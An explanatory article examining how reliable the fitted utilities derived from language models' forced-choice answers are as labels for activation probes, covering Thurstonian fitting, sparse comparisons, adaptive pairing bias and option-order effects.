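# How reliable are the fitted utilities that activation probes are trained to predict?

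## From forced choices to a probe score

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer when asked which of two things it prefers. One answer means little, but thousands of answers about hundreds of things may fit together into a ranking, which some researchers now treat as a measurement. They ask the model to choose between pairs of outcomes or tasks, and use its choices to compute a number for each item, called its utility. Then they record the model's internal activity while it reads about an item, and fit a simple formula, called a probe, that predicts the utility from that activity. When researchers report that a probe predicts a model's preferences with a correlation of 0.87 or 0.94, they mean its correlation with these computed utilities. The utilities are estimates, so the probe's score is only as informative as those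 estimates.

Part of the interest comes from AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call evaluative representations, internal features that encode how much a model values something and that the model uses in choosing. For example, a mind can represent ice cream as cold (descriptive) or as good (evaluative). An earlier write-up by Gilg, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, explains that philosophers have proposed two main grounds on which an AI system might count morally, robust agency (roughly, having desires and pursuing goals) and sentience (having experiences that feel good or bad), and that evaluative representations play a part in both. Finding them would therefore be some evidence, though far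 from proof, of welfare-relevant properties. Gilg and colleagues did not test for consciousness or welfare, and they do not take their results to show that language models can have experiences that feel good or bad. They also see a practical use for a probe that generalises, because it would estimate how a model values a new task without a new round of comparisons.

### Turning choices into utilities

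A forced choice makes the model pick one of two options, with no neutral answer allowed. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented each pair as two observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to respond with only "A" or "B". One pair compared saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion with saving a child from a terminal illness. Most of the outcomes are less dramatic and have little to do with one another, such as the model receiving a kayak, the Federal Reserve raising interest rates by 2%, or a famous athlete setting a world record. The model has to choose even if it has no preference between a kayak and a rise in interest rates.

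Language models normally draw each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different answers. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded the share of answers that went to each option. If the kayak is chosen 16 times out of 20, its choice probability against the other option is 0.8. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) uses the same method on 144 scenarios, few enough to cover every pair. With ten queries for each of the 10,296 pairs, it made 102,960 queries in all.

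A table of proportions is not yet a ranking. To get one, both studies use a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It assumes that an outcome $o$ has no single fixed utility. Each time a comparison comes up, the utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$:

$$U(o) \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(o), \sigma^2(o))$$

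The option with the higher draw wins. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean $\mu(x)-\mu(y)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)$, and $x$ wins whenever that difference is above zero. Divide the gap in means by the standard deviation of that difference and call the result $z$:

$$z = \frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}$$

The probability that $x$ wins is then

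$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi(z)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. If the kayak has a mean of 1, a coffee mug has a mean of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, then the denominator is 1 and the kayak wins with probability $\Phi(1)$, about 84%. If both variances are 2 instead, the same gap in means gives a probability of only $\Phi(0.5)$, about 69%. How often one item beats another therefore depends on the assumed noise as well as the means.

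In practice, the means and variances are unknown and have to be inferred from the observed choices. Gilg and colleagues use maximum likelihood, in which a computer searches for the parameter values that make the model's choices most probable. With a single pair, a choice probability of 0.8 simply corresponds to a gap of 0.84 standard deviations between the means. With hundreds of items, each compared with many others, usually no set of values reproduces every choice proportion, so the fit is a compromise. The estimated mean for an item is its fitted utility, which serves as the label when someone trains a probe to predict it.

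Fitted utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every mean leaves all predicted choices unchanged, as does doubling every mean and every standard deviation. A utility is therefore informative only relative to others from the same fit, and a negative utility does not mean that the model dislikes the item.

A standard check on the fit doesn't involve a probe. The researchers set aside some of the pairs, fit the utilities to the rest, and count the held-out pairs in which the model more often chose the item with the higher utility. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, Mazeika and colleagues got 92.0% on held-out pairs, against 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a later study that uses their framework, sets a threshold of 0.85 and reports that all 28 of its utility fits passed. The test is fairly forgiving because it considers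 only which item the model prefers in each pair, not how strongly. A fit that turns a 55% preference into a 95% preference would score just as well, even though its utilities would be badly wrong.

The main alternative to the Thurstonian model is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score $s$ and turns score differences into probabilities with the logistic curve, $P(x \succ y) = 1/(1+e^{-(s_x - s_y)})$. If $x$ scores 1 higher than $y$, the probability of choosing $x$ is about 73%. The logistic and normal curves are very similar after rescaling.

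### Predicting utilities from activations

As a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, has 62 layers, each with 5,376 numbers per token. It is open-weight, so outsiders can run it on their own machines and record its activations. Gilg and colleagues recorded the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. For Gemma, they recorded it at the end-of-turn token, which marks the end of the user's message. At that point the model has processed the whole task but has not started its reply.

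A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. If $h$ is the activation vector, the predicted utility is $\hat{u} = w \cdot h + b$, with one weight in $w$ for each number in $h$. For example, with two activations, 2 and 1, weights of 0.5 and −0.2, and no constant, the predicted utility is 0.8. *What Do Llamas Really Think?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual reason for using such a simple formula, which is that a probe should not be so expressive that it needs interpreting itself. A large neural network trained on the activations might learn to compute which tasks the model prefers. A weighted sum is much less able to do that, so its success suggests that the information was already in the activations in a simple form. That information may not be about utility, though, because if the model prefers maths, a probe can score well just by detecting that a task is a maths problem.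 The usual test for this is to compare the probe with baselines and evaluate it on held-out topics.

Even a weighted sum can fit too much. With 5,376 weights and about 4,000 training tasks, ordinary least squares can generally match every training label exactly, including whatever part of each label is noise. Ridge regression prevents this by charging for large weights. It picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise

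$$\sum_i (u_i - w \cdot h_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $u_i$ is the fitted utility of task $i$ and $\alpha$ sets how heavy the charge is. A larger $\alpha$ gives smaller weights and a smoother formula that follows individual labels less closely. Researchers choose $\alpha$ by trying several values on tasks they kept out of training. In the case of Gemma the exact choice hardly matters: at layer 32, Gilg and colleagues found correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 on validation tasks as they raised $\alpha$ from 1,000 to 4,642 to 21,544.

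Two kinds of probe score are in common use. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely predictions and labels follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Shifting the predictions or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change it, which suits utilities because they have no fixed zero or unit. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model chose the item with the higher predicted utility. Random guessing gives, on average, a correlation of 0 and a pairwise accuracy of 50%. Suppose three tasks have fitted utilities −1, 0 and 1, and a probe predicts −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The correlation is about 0.79. If the model always chose the task with the higher fitted utility, the probe gets two of the three pairs right, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. A correlation of 0.79 therefore doesn't mean that the probe predicts 79% of choices correctly.

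### Two pipelines

Mazeika and colleagues trained their probes directly on preference data covering 500 textual outcomes. The language model reads one outcome at a time, and the probe predicts a mean and a variance from the activations. These replace the freely fitted means and variances in the Thurstonian formula. Training adjusts the probe's weights until the formula reproduces the model's choices. The score is accuracy on test choices at the best-performing layer. They tested three of Meta's Llama models, with about 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The smallest model's probe stayed near chance, while the largest model's probe came close to the accuracy of utilities fitted without activations. They concluded that utility representations exist inside the larger models.

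Tang and colleagues had already fed a probe's output straight into a choice model in 2023, using the Bradley-Terry formula and single words. For a question such as which of two numbers is larger, their probe scores each number from its own hidden vector, and the difference between the scores gives the probability of the choice.

Gilg and colleagues first fit utilities, then train a separate regression to predict them. Their items are tasks, drawn from 6,000 prompts in five public collections: real user requests to ChatGPT, short instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and prompts that set a model's values against each other. Their forced choice also differs from that of Mazeika and colleagues. The template in Gilg's earlier write-up shows the model two tasks and tells it, "Choose one and complete it." The model names its choice and then has to do that task. Gilg and colleagues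 call this revealed preference, whereas Mazeika and colleagues class their own data as mainly stated preference, because the letter the model prints has no consequences.

They fitted one utility per task from these choices. They then gave the model each task alone, as an ordinary user request, recorded its activations, and used ridge regression to predict the utilities from the activations. They used about 4,000 tasks for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. The test utilities came from an independent round of comparisons on separate tasks. The predictions correlated with the test utilities at about 0.867 on Gemma-3-27B and about 0.943 on Qwen-3.5-122B, a larger model from Alibaba.

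Gilg's earlier version of the experiment used 10,000 training tasks and 4,000 new ones for evaluation, half for tuning and half for the test. On Gemma-3-27B, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports a correlation of 0.86 and a pairwise accuracy of 77%. The later probe did as well with less than half the training tasks, which suggests that a shortage of tasks did not limit the score, though the layer, the token and the task sample changed too.

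In both pipelines the probe's input comes from a single item. A reader of the write-up wondered whether the probe might just be detecting what the model was about to write, and Gilg replied that it cannot compare two tasks, because its input comes from one task prompt with no choice in it. So if a model leans towards option A, the probe's input doesn't reflect that lean. The lean can affect the probe only through the choices used to train it.

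### Grading against an estimate

A language model's fitted utilities can be checked only against more forced choices, perhaps with different wording or order, because no better measure exists. In a footnote to the earlier write-up, Gilg calls the fitted utilities "a noisy estimate of the model's preferences". The correlation of 0.867 is therefore between two estimates, one read from activations and one computed from choices. Its square is 0.75, so the probe's predictions account for about three quarters of the variance in the Gemma test labels. The correlation alone does not show whether the other quarter is real preference that the probe misses or error in the labels that no probe could predict. Such error would keep the highest achievable score below 1.

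It helps to split a fitted utility into parts:

$$\text{label} = t + b + e$$

Here $t$ is the quantity the researchers want to measure, $b$ is systematic error, which recurs in every run, and $e$ is random error, which changes from run to run.

Random error comes mostly from having too few answers. Suppose the model would choose one task over another 70% of the time in the long run, and the researchers ask ten times. They could easily get six, seven or eight wins. With the noise term set to 1, those results imply utility gaps of 0.25, 0.52 and 0.84, so two runs on the same pair can give gaps that differ by a factor of three. Further comparisons with other items bring the estimate closer to its long-run value.

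No amount of repetition does that for systematic error. If a model favours whatever comes first, and a study always lists the same task first, that task's utility comes out too high in the first run and too high by about the same amount in the tenth. The usual summary of stability, reliability, is the share of variance in the fitted utilities that would recur if the measurement were repeated under stated conditions. If $e$ is unrelated to the rest, that is

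$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(t+b)}{\mathrm{Var}(t+b)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The bias $b$ sits in the numerator along with $t$. Two runs can agree almost perfectly and share the same mistake.

What belongs in $b$ depends on what the researcher wants to measure. If changing "prefer" to "select" shifted some of the utilities, that would not be an error for a researcher interested only in how the model answers one fixed prompt, but for one who wants to know what the model values regardless of wording, it would be a systematic error in every study that used a single wording. Welfare research needs something like the broader sense of what a model values. Gilg and colleagues note that being a welfare subject seems to require broadly consistent preferences.

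Random and systematic errors also affect a probe's score differently. Fresh random error in the test labels is unrelated to the activations, so the probe cannot predict it and scores lower. A systematic error may well be predictable. Suppose the choice prompt nudges the model towards short tasks, and the activations encode how long a task is. A probe trained on the resulting utilities will learn to favour short tasks, and this will raise its score on any test labels that come from the same prompt. Gilg and colleagues used an independent test run, so a probe gains nothing by memorising the noise in its training labels, but a bias in the prompt would be present in both runs.

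## Fitting utilities to a limited set of comparisons

Researchers can't ask about every pair enough times to make random error small, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The 10,000 tasks in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* form about 50 million pairs, and Gilg made about 15 comparisons per task. If each comparison counts towards both of its tasks, that comes to 75,000 comparisons, which cover at most one pair in 670, so the fitted utilities are only predictions for all the other pairs.

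### How the fit works

The write-up uses a simple version of the Thurstonian model. Every task has the same noise, and the unit makes the denominator equal to 1:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi(\mu_A - \mu_B)$$

Suppose a model chooses to write a limerick over a recipe in 8 answers out of 10. For any candidate gap $d$ between the two utilities, the probability of getting exactly those answers is

$$L(d) = \Phi(d)^8 \, (1-\Phi(d))^2$$

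The likelihood is the probability of the observed answers given a utility gap. It peaks at 0.0067 for a gap of 0.84, where the predicted choice probability is 80%, and falls to 0.0050 at gaps of 0.5 and 1.2. The observed answers are only about a quarter less probable at those two gaps, so ten answers do little to rule them out.

With many items, the likelihoods of all the pairs multiply together. Computers work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

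$$\ell(\mu) = \sum_{\text{pairs } (x,y)} \left[ w_{xy} \log \Phi(\mu_x - \mu_y) + w_{yx} \log \Phi(\mu_y - \mu_x) \right]$$

Here $w_{xy}$ is the number of times the model chose $x$ over $y$. The computer adjusts all the utilities together until the sum stops rising.

The third task in this example is a geometry proof. The model picks the recipe over the proof 7 times out of 10 and the limerick over the proof 8 times out of 10. Fitting each pair separately would give gaps of 0.84 (limerick over recipe), 0.52 (recipe over proof) and 0.84 (limerick over proof). No three utilities can produce those gaps, because the first two add up to 1.37 and the third would have to equal their sum. The maximum-likelihood compromise puts the limerick 0.66 above the recipe and the recipe 0.37 above the proof. The implied choice probabilities are 75%, 64% and 85%, against observed shares of 80%, 70% and 80%.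 The limerick's lead over the recipe shrank from 0.84 to 0.66 only because of answers about the proof.

For the Bradley-Terry model the compromise has a neat form, which Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, set out for educational testing, where examiners compare pupils' work in pairs. At the maximum, every item $r$ satisfies

$$w_r = \sum_j m_{rj} \, p_{rj}$$

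where $w_r$ is the item's total number of wins, $m_{rj}$ is the number of times it met item $j$, and $p_{rj}$ is its fitted probability of beating $j$. In other words, the fit gives each item exactly as many expected wins as it really had. Two items with equal numbers of wins can still get different scores, if one of them faced stronger rivals. An error in a rival's score therefore passes on to every item that met it.

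### What the answers leave undetermined

Fitted utilities have no natural zero, so the software has to set one by convention, for example by making the average utility zero. In the simple model, no other convention is necessary, because fixing the noise also fixes the unit. The version that Mazeika and colleagues use gives each outcome its own variance, so the unit has to be set by a second convention. The choice of zero affects the error bars. If the analyst sets the utility of one badly measured item to zero, that item's error carries over to every other utility, although the gaps among the others are as accurate as before.

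A more serious problem arises if some groups of items are never compared with each other, even indirectly. If no chain of compared pairs connects the maths problems to the recipes, then adding 5 to the utility of every maths problem changes none of the predicted choices, and the data contain no information about which group the model prefers. A single linking pair formally solves this, but the position of one whole group relative to the other then depends on that pair. If chance shifts the fitted gap in that pair by 0.3 in favour of the maths problem, every maths problem comes out 0.3 too high relative to every recipe. Averaging over many maths problems would not remove this shared error.

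Even a well-connected set of comparisons may not give every item a finite utility. Suppose a task wins all 15 of its comparisons, and every task it is compared with has a utility of zero. The likelihood is $\Phi(\mu)^{15}$, which is 0.07 at a utility of 1, 0.71 at 2, 0.98 at 3 and 0.9995 at 4. It keeps rising as the utility increases, so the best-fitting utility is infinite, and the number the software reports depends on when it stops searching. Statisticians call this separation. Similarly, an item that loses every comparison has a best-fitting utility of minus infinity, and the fitted gap between two groups is infinite if one group wins every comparison between them.

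Separation can occur even without an extraordinary item. A task that beats each of its rivals 93% of the time, a gap of 1.5, has about a 35% chance of winning all 15 comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed one set of 150 school essays with about 13 judgements per essay, and eight of the essays had won or lost every time. The list of outcomes in Mazeika and colleagues includes an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, which could easily lose every comparison.

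The usual remedy is regularisation, which here means a penalty that pulls extreme scores back towards the middle. One popular version changes the win counts slightly:

$$w_r \;\rightarrow\; w_r + \varepsilon\left(1 - \frac{2 w_r}{m_r}\right)$$

where $m_r$ is the item's total number of comparisons. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the default in the software that Hamilton and Tawn describe, 15 wins out of 15 count as 14.7, and no wins count as 0.3. Against rivals with a score of zero, the perfect record then gives a Bradley-Terry score of $\log(14.7/0.3)$, or about 3.9. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it would be about 5.0. The answers show only that the item belongs near the top, and the analyst's choice of constant decides how far above the rest it sits. Another version adds an imaginary item of average quality, against which every real item wins and loses a fraction of a comparison.

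Extreme utilities are therefore the least trustworthy in a sparse fit. For this reason, when Gilg and colleagues listed the tasks that each persona (a character the model plays) liked most and least, they considered only the better-measured half of the tasks, to keep out what they call "fitting-noise outliers". Such outliers also matter for probes because ridge regression minimises squared errors, so one label that is far too high can pull the weights more than many labels that are slightly off. A few bad extremes in the test labels can also noticeably lower a Pearson correlation.

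### How much fifteen comparisons reveal

For items with less extreme records, there is a standard way to work out how accurate the utilities should be. The Fisher information measures how sharply the likelihood peaks, and so how precisely an answer locates the utility. For one comparison at a true gap of $d$ it is

$$I(d) = \frac{\varphi(d)^2}{\Phi(d)\,(1-\Phi(d))}$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For evenly matched items, $d = 0$, and the information is $0.399^2/0.25$, or about 0.637. Information from separate comparisons adds up, so 15 of them give 9.55. The standard error, the typical size of the estimation error, is roughly one over the square root of the total, which is 0.32.

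An error of 0.32 would turn a true choice probability of 50% into a predicted 63%. If two neighbouring tasks have true utilities 0.46 apart, and each fitted utility has an independent error of this size, the tasks come out in the wrong order about 16% of the time.

This is close to the best result 15 comparisons can give, because the calculation assumes evenly matched rivals whose utilities are already known. The next table shows results for less evenly matched rivals whose utilities are still known.

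| True gap | Chance that the stronger item wins | Information per comparison | Standard error after 15 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.637 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.439 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 0.131 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | 2.1 |

Lopsided pairs provide little information because their results are nearly certain in advance. If the model picks a harmless question over a request for help with fraud, that choice hardly narrows down how much more it likes the question. The last row is too optimistic because, at a gap of 3, the stronger item wins all 15 comparisons 98% of the time, and then the utility has no finite estimate.

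In practice the rivals' utilities are estimates too, and their errors matter more when a task is compared with fewer rivals. If a task is compared with 15 different rivals, each with 15 comparisons of its own, their errors mostly cancel and the task's standard error rises only to about 0.34. If it is compared with the same rival 15 times, and that rival's position in the pool has a standard error of 0.32, the two errors combine to about 0.46. Comparisons with new rivals therefore place a task within the whole pool more precisely than repeated comparisons with the same one.

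### Letting earlier answers choose the next pairs

Since close pairs are the most informative, it is tempting to ask mainly about those. But nobody knows which pairs are close until some of the answers are in. Mazeika and colleagues handle this with active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the next questions. It begins with a random regular graph, meaning that it pairs every outcome with the same number of randomly chosen others, two by default. It asks the language model about those pairs and fits a first set of utilities. Then it repeats the following steps:

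1. For every pair it has not yet asked about, it computes the gap between the fitted means, and adds up the comparisons that the two outcomes have had so far.
2. It keeps the pairs that fall both in the closest tenth by gap and in the lowest fifth by number of comparisons. If too few pairs qualify, it relaxes both limits.
3. It draws a random batch from these, 500 pairs by default, and makes up any shortfall with random pairs.
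4. It asks about the new pairs and refits all the utilities.

The limit on the gap favours informative pairs, while the limit on past comparisons prevents a few outcomes from taking up most of the queries. Mazeika and colleagues report that this procedure reaches higher accuracy than random sampling with the same number of queries. For 500 outcomes, it used 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or 7%, so each outcome was compared with about 36 others, with 20 answers per pair. That is about 700 answers per outcome, against about 15 per task in Gilg's write-up, so random error should be much smaller, although the fit also has to estimate a variance for every outcome.

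The program selects close pairs using its current estimates, which are poor at first. Each outcome is initially compared with two others, so the outcomes form closed rings, usually several separate ones, and the first fit has no information about how one ring compares with another. Some of the pairs the program selects as close will therefore be lopsided. This mostly corrects itself, since an outcome that is repeatedly preferred to its supposed equals moves up in the next fit, but it uses up questions. Another drawback of concentrating on close pairs is that the order of the options decides the answer most often in these pairs.

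The procedure has an optional last stage that Mazeika and colleagues call pseudolabels. After the final round, the program uses the fitted utilities to predict the winner of each pair the language model was never asked to compare. It adds the sufficiently confident predictions to the data as if the language model had given them, then refits once more. These predictions add no new information about the language model's preferences. If the program enters the predicted probability itself, the fit doesn't change, because the utilities already reproduce it. If it enters an outright win instead, a predicted probability of 95% is recorded as 100%, and refitting moves the two utilities further apart.

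Pseudolabels can also reinforce a mistake. If a few unlucky answers made an outcome's estimated utility too low, the final fit would include many predicted losses for that outcome. With 500 outcomes, there are nearly 13 unasked pairs for each one asked, so if most of them passed the threshold, pseudolabels would far outnumber real answers. A standard error that counted pseudolabels as data would be much too small. Anyone using these utilities as probe labels should therefore compute error bars from the real answers alone.

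### What exam researchers found about adaptive pairing

Educational researchers had a long dispute about the same idea. In adaptive comparative judgement, examiners compare two pieces of work at a time and pick the better one, and a computer uses the results so far to choose the next pairs. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) recounts the method's history. A project at Goldsmiths, University of London, used it to assess about 350 design portfolios from 17 schools. The 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs. For the first four rounds the system matched portfolios with similar numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and after that it matched them by estimated quality. It aimed for pairs in which the odds of one portfolio beating the other were about two to one. Closer pairs were hard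 for human judges, and pairs at these odds still gave 90% of the maximum information.

Studies that used the method reported very high reliability. They relied on a statistic called scale separation reliability, which comes entirely from the fit:

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{S^2 - \text{MSE}}{S^2}$$

SSR estimates the proportion of the variance in the fitted scores that is not noise. It is calculated by subtracting MSE, the average squared standard error of the scores, from their variance, $S^2$, and dividing the result by $S^2$. If the fit stretches the scale and the standard errors do not grow in proportion, SSR rises without any improvement in the measurement.

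Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that this happens, and that adaptive pairing can give an SSR above 0.8 even when the data are random. If all the items are equal in quality and a coin flip decides every comparison, the computer soon begins to match lucky winners with each other. The winner of such a match gets credit for beating a strong rival, although neither item is strong. After several rounds, the fitted utilities are spread over a wide range purely by chance.

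Hamilton and Tawn prove that the same set of answers gives the same maximum-likelihood scores whether the pairing was random or adaptive, so the fitting formula is not the source of the bias. But misleading sets of answers occur more often under adaptive pairing, because it matches strong items with each other more often. One of them has to win, and its score can become extreme after a handful of comparisons. In their simulations with 100 items and 20 rounds, all four penalties they tried kept the bias small under random pairing, but only one recovered the true spread of scores under Swiss pairing.

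Real essays gave a similar result. Bramley and Vitello collected judgements of 150 English exam essays twice, once with adaptive pairing and once with random pairing. According to Hamilton and Tawn, the standard deviation of the fitted scores was 4.65 in the adaptive study and 1.77 in the random one. A single fit to all the judgements, about 31 per essay, gave a standard deviation of 1.52. The adaptive study's reliability statistic was 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after a correction based on 20 essays for which nearly every pair had been compared. The random study's was 0.72. So adaptive pairing may have improved reliability somewhat, but much of the apparent gain came from the stretched scale. Kimbell reports that the company behind the software accepted the criticism and changed its algorithm.

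Much of this should apply to language models, because the pairing rule and the fit cause the distortion whether a person or a model makes the choices. Mazeika and colleagues favour pairs with close fitted utilities, and Gilg selected pairs with the same algorithm. Gilg's write-up also reports about 15 comparisons per task, close to the 13 or 14 judgements per essay in the exam studies. A reliability figure computed only from the spread and standard errors of such a fit would deserve little trust.

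The size of the effect probably does not transfer. The algorithm of Mazeika and colleagues draws at random from a fairly wide band of close pairs, and their 20 answers per pair make it much harder for one lucky win to inflate a utility. The main published results also do not rely on SSR. Accuracy on held-out choices is a safer test, because spurious differences between equal items do not help to predict new answers. A random chooser scores about 50% on this test, even if its SSR is high. Agreement between separate runs, such as the correlation of 0.94 across seeds in Gilg's write-up, is also safer, because luck in one run does not predict luck in the next.

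Stretching all the utilities by the same factor would not change a probe's Pearson correlation, but adaptive pairing tends to exaggerate the extremes most. Suppose five tasks have true utilities of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the fit returns −4, −1, 0, 1 and 4. A probe that predicted the true utilities perfectly would have a correlation of 0.976 with the fitted utilities, though its pairwise accuracy against them would be 100%. The loss in correlation is small here but would be larger with more severe outliers, which is one reason to report pairwise accuracy as well.

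Hamilton and Tawn also offer a correction for the bias. The analyst treats the fitted scores as true, simulates new sets of answers with the same pairing rule, and refits the scores to each set. The average difference between the refitted scores and the starting scores estimates the bias, which the analyst then subtracts. In their simulations, this brought the bias close to zero under both kinds of pairing, and the spread of the refitted scores also gave error bars. For language models, the correction would need no further queries, since the simulated answers are generated from the fitted scores, but it assumes that the choice model is right.

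### Changing the pool of items

Each utility also depends on which other items are in the pool, because those are the items it can be compared with. Gilg and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-27B by leaving out one of their five task collections at a time. Each time, they removed the collection's training tasks and every stored comparison involving them, refitted the utilities, and trained a new probe on the remaining tasks. They then measured how well the new utilities agreed with the old ones on those remaining tasks. They also compared the directions of the new and original probes' weights using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

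| Collection left out | Tasks remaining | Correlation of new and old utilities | Cosine of new and old probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BailBench (harmful requests) | 3,600 | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST (value conflicts) | 3,398 | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| WildChat (real user requests) | 3,001 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 2,996 | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| Alpaca (short instructions) | 3,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |

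The utilities held up well, given that some refits lost a quarter of the tasks. Agreement between the old and new fits mostly fell as more tasks were removed. It fell least for the smallest collection and most for the three largest. This suggests that losing comparisons mattered more than what any one collection contained, but that may not be the whole explanation. The two fits share all of the remaining comparisons, so they should agree closely. If the labels were about as repeatable as in Gilg's earlier runs (0.94), losing a random quarter of the comparisons would still leave a correlation of about 0.99.

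The extra disagreement could have several sources. Some tasks may have lost their comparisons with the only tasks the model had chosen over them, which would push their fitted utilities towards infinity. Removing a collection may also have cut links between the remaining groups, or narrowed the range of utilities, which by itself lowers a correlation. Or the model's choices may not fit a single scale, in which case a task's utility depends on which tasks it is compared with. Gilg and colleagues' experiment cannot separate these possibilities, but deleting the same number of tasks at random would show how much of the change comes from having less data.

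The probe directions changed more. A cosine of 0.705 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The changed utilities cannot be the only cause, because leaving out STRESS-TEST changed the utilities less than leaving out WildChat did, yet changed the probe's direction more. The probe also lost the activations of every removed task, and Gilg and colleagues chose its ridge penalty again. Training two probes on the same remaining tasks, one with the old utilities and one with the new, would isolate the effect of the changed utilities.

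A large angle between the old and new probes' weights doesn't have to mean very different predictions either. Many of Gemma's activations vary together, so different sets of weights can give nearly the same scores. Gilg and colleagues make this point about probes for different personas, whose weights were close to perpendicular even though each probe could partly predict the other personas' utilities. Comparing the old and new probes' predictions on the same held-out tasks would better show whether the pool had changed what the probe measures.

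## Option order and answer letters

In each pair, one option comes first, and in most studies it also carries the letter A. An order effect is a tendency to choose an option because of its position or letter, and in language models it is often large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) covers experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by language models. Across 27 runs, the share of answers choosing the first text ranged from 11%, for GPT-3.5 judging film summaries, to 92%, for Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions. A model that ignored order would choose the first text about half the time if every pair appeared in both orders.

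The size of the order effect depends on the model and the task, and it can change between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first option 11% of the time in one run of a comparison and 49% in another on the same day. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which infers willingness to pay from choices, found that Llama 3.2 3B always chose the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no order effect. Yet Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to choose "A" in the pairs where its preference was least clear. An estimate of a model's bias from one study may therefore not apply to another.

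Researchers also disagree about whether models favour a letter or a place in the list. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that the size of option-order bias is well established but its direction is disputed, with some evidence that models favour particular letters. Mazeika and colleagues always list A first in their prompts, so either preference could produce the same answers. The distinction matters little for fitting utilities, because swapping the two options changes both the letter and position of each. Mazeika and colleagues also replaced A and B with other labels, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2, and the utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated.

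### Both orders, or one order at random

Mazeika and colleagues ask about each pair ten times in each order, so a model that always replies "A" gives each option ten wins out of 20, and the bias cancels exactly. Gilg and colleagues instead assign each pair to one of the two orders at random. On average, a task then comes first as often as it comes second, but in any one run some tasks come first more often than others.

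Suppose a model always picks the first task, whatever it is. With random orders, each of a task's 15 comparisons is a coin flip. The task wins 7.5 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9, and the fit turns these lucky and unlucky draws into a spread of utilities. A new run with new orders would produce a different spread. Randomisation has therefore turned a position bias, which could have recurred in every run, into random error. (If the second run reused the first run's orders, the error would recur after all.)

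The loss of precision is easier to see for a model that has real preferences. Suppose coming first adds 1 to a task's utility on the Thurstonian scale, so the model picks the first of two equally good tasks 84% of the time. Under random order, its answer about two such tasks is still a coin flip overall, so the answers are as noisy as they would be without the position effect. But a small real difference between the tasks changes the answer only 61% as often, because position decides most comparisons. For a task compared with 15 equally good tasks of known utility, the standard error on the true scale rises from 0.32 to 0.53. If the same number of answers is split evenly between the two orders, it rises only to 0.39.

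Asking about a pair several times in the same order doesn't solve the problem, because the same task gets the bonus each time. A stable overall average can also hide errors in individual items. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports an example from a social-bias test that includes "unknown" as an answer. Using a single fixed arrangement of the options changed the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but 7.8% of the items switched between "unknown" and a substantive answer when the options moved. A probe learns from each item's label, so these errors matter even if they cancel out in the average.

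### Does "always pick A" mean indifference?

Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects do not show that a model lacks meaningful preferences. On their account, a model that has to choose between two things it values equally can express indifference by always picking the same letter. Averaging over both orders then correctly records the pair as 50–50.

For example, when they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. At $10,000 it took the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it took the car in both. So GPT-4o does respond to the amount, and the order changes its choice only at amounts in between. In random samples of pairs without a clear winner, GPT-4o tended to favour "A", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Across a wide range of models, utilities fitted with averaging over the two orders predicted held-out choices markedly better than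 utilities fitted without it. They regard this as strong evidence for the indifference account.

Some readers drew a different conclusion from the same order effects. They argued that if position often influences the answer more than the options do, the preferences must be weak, and the study may be measuring something else. Others replied that order is just one of many sources of variance, and that the Thurstonian model already includes a variance term.

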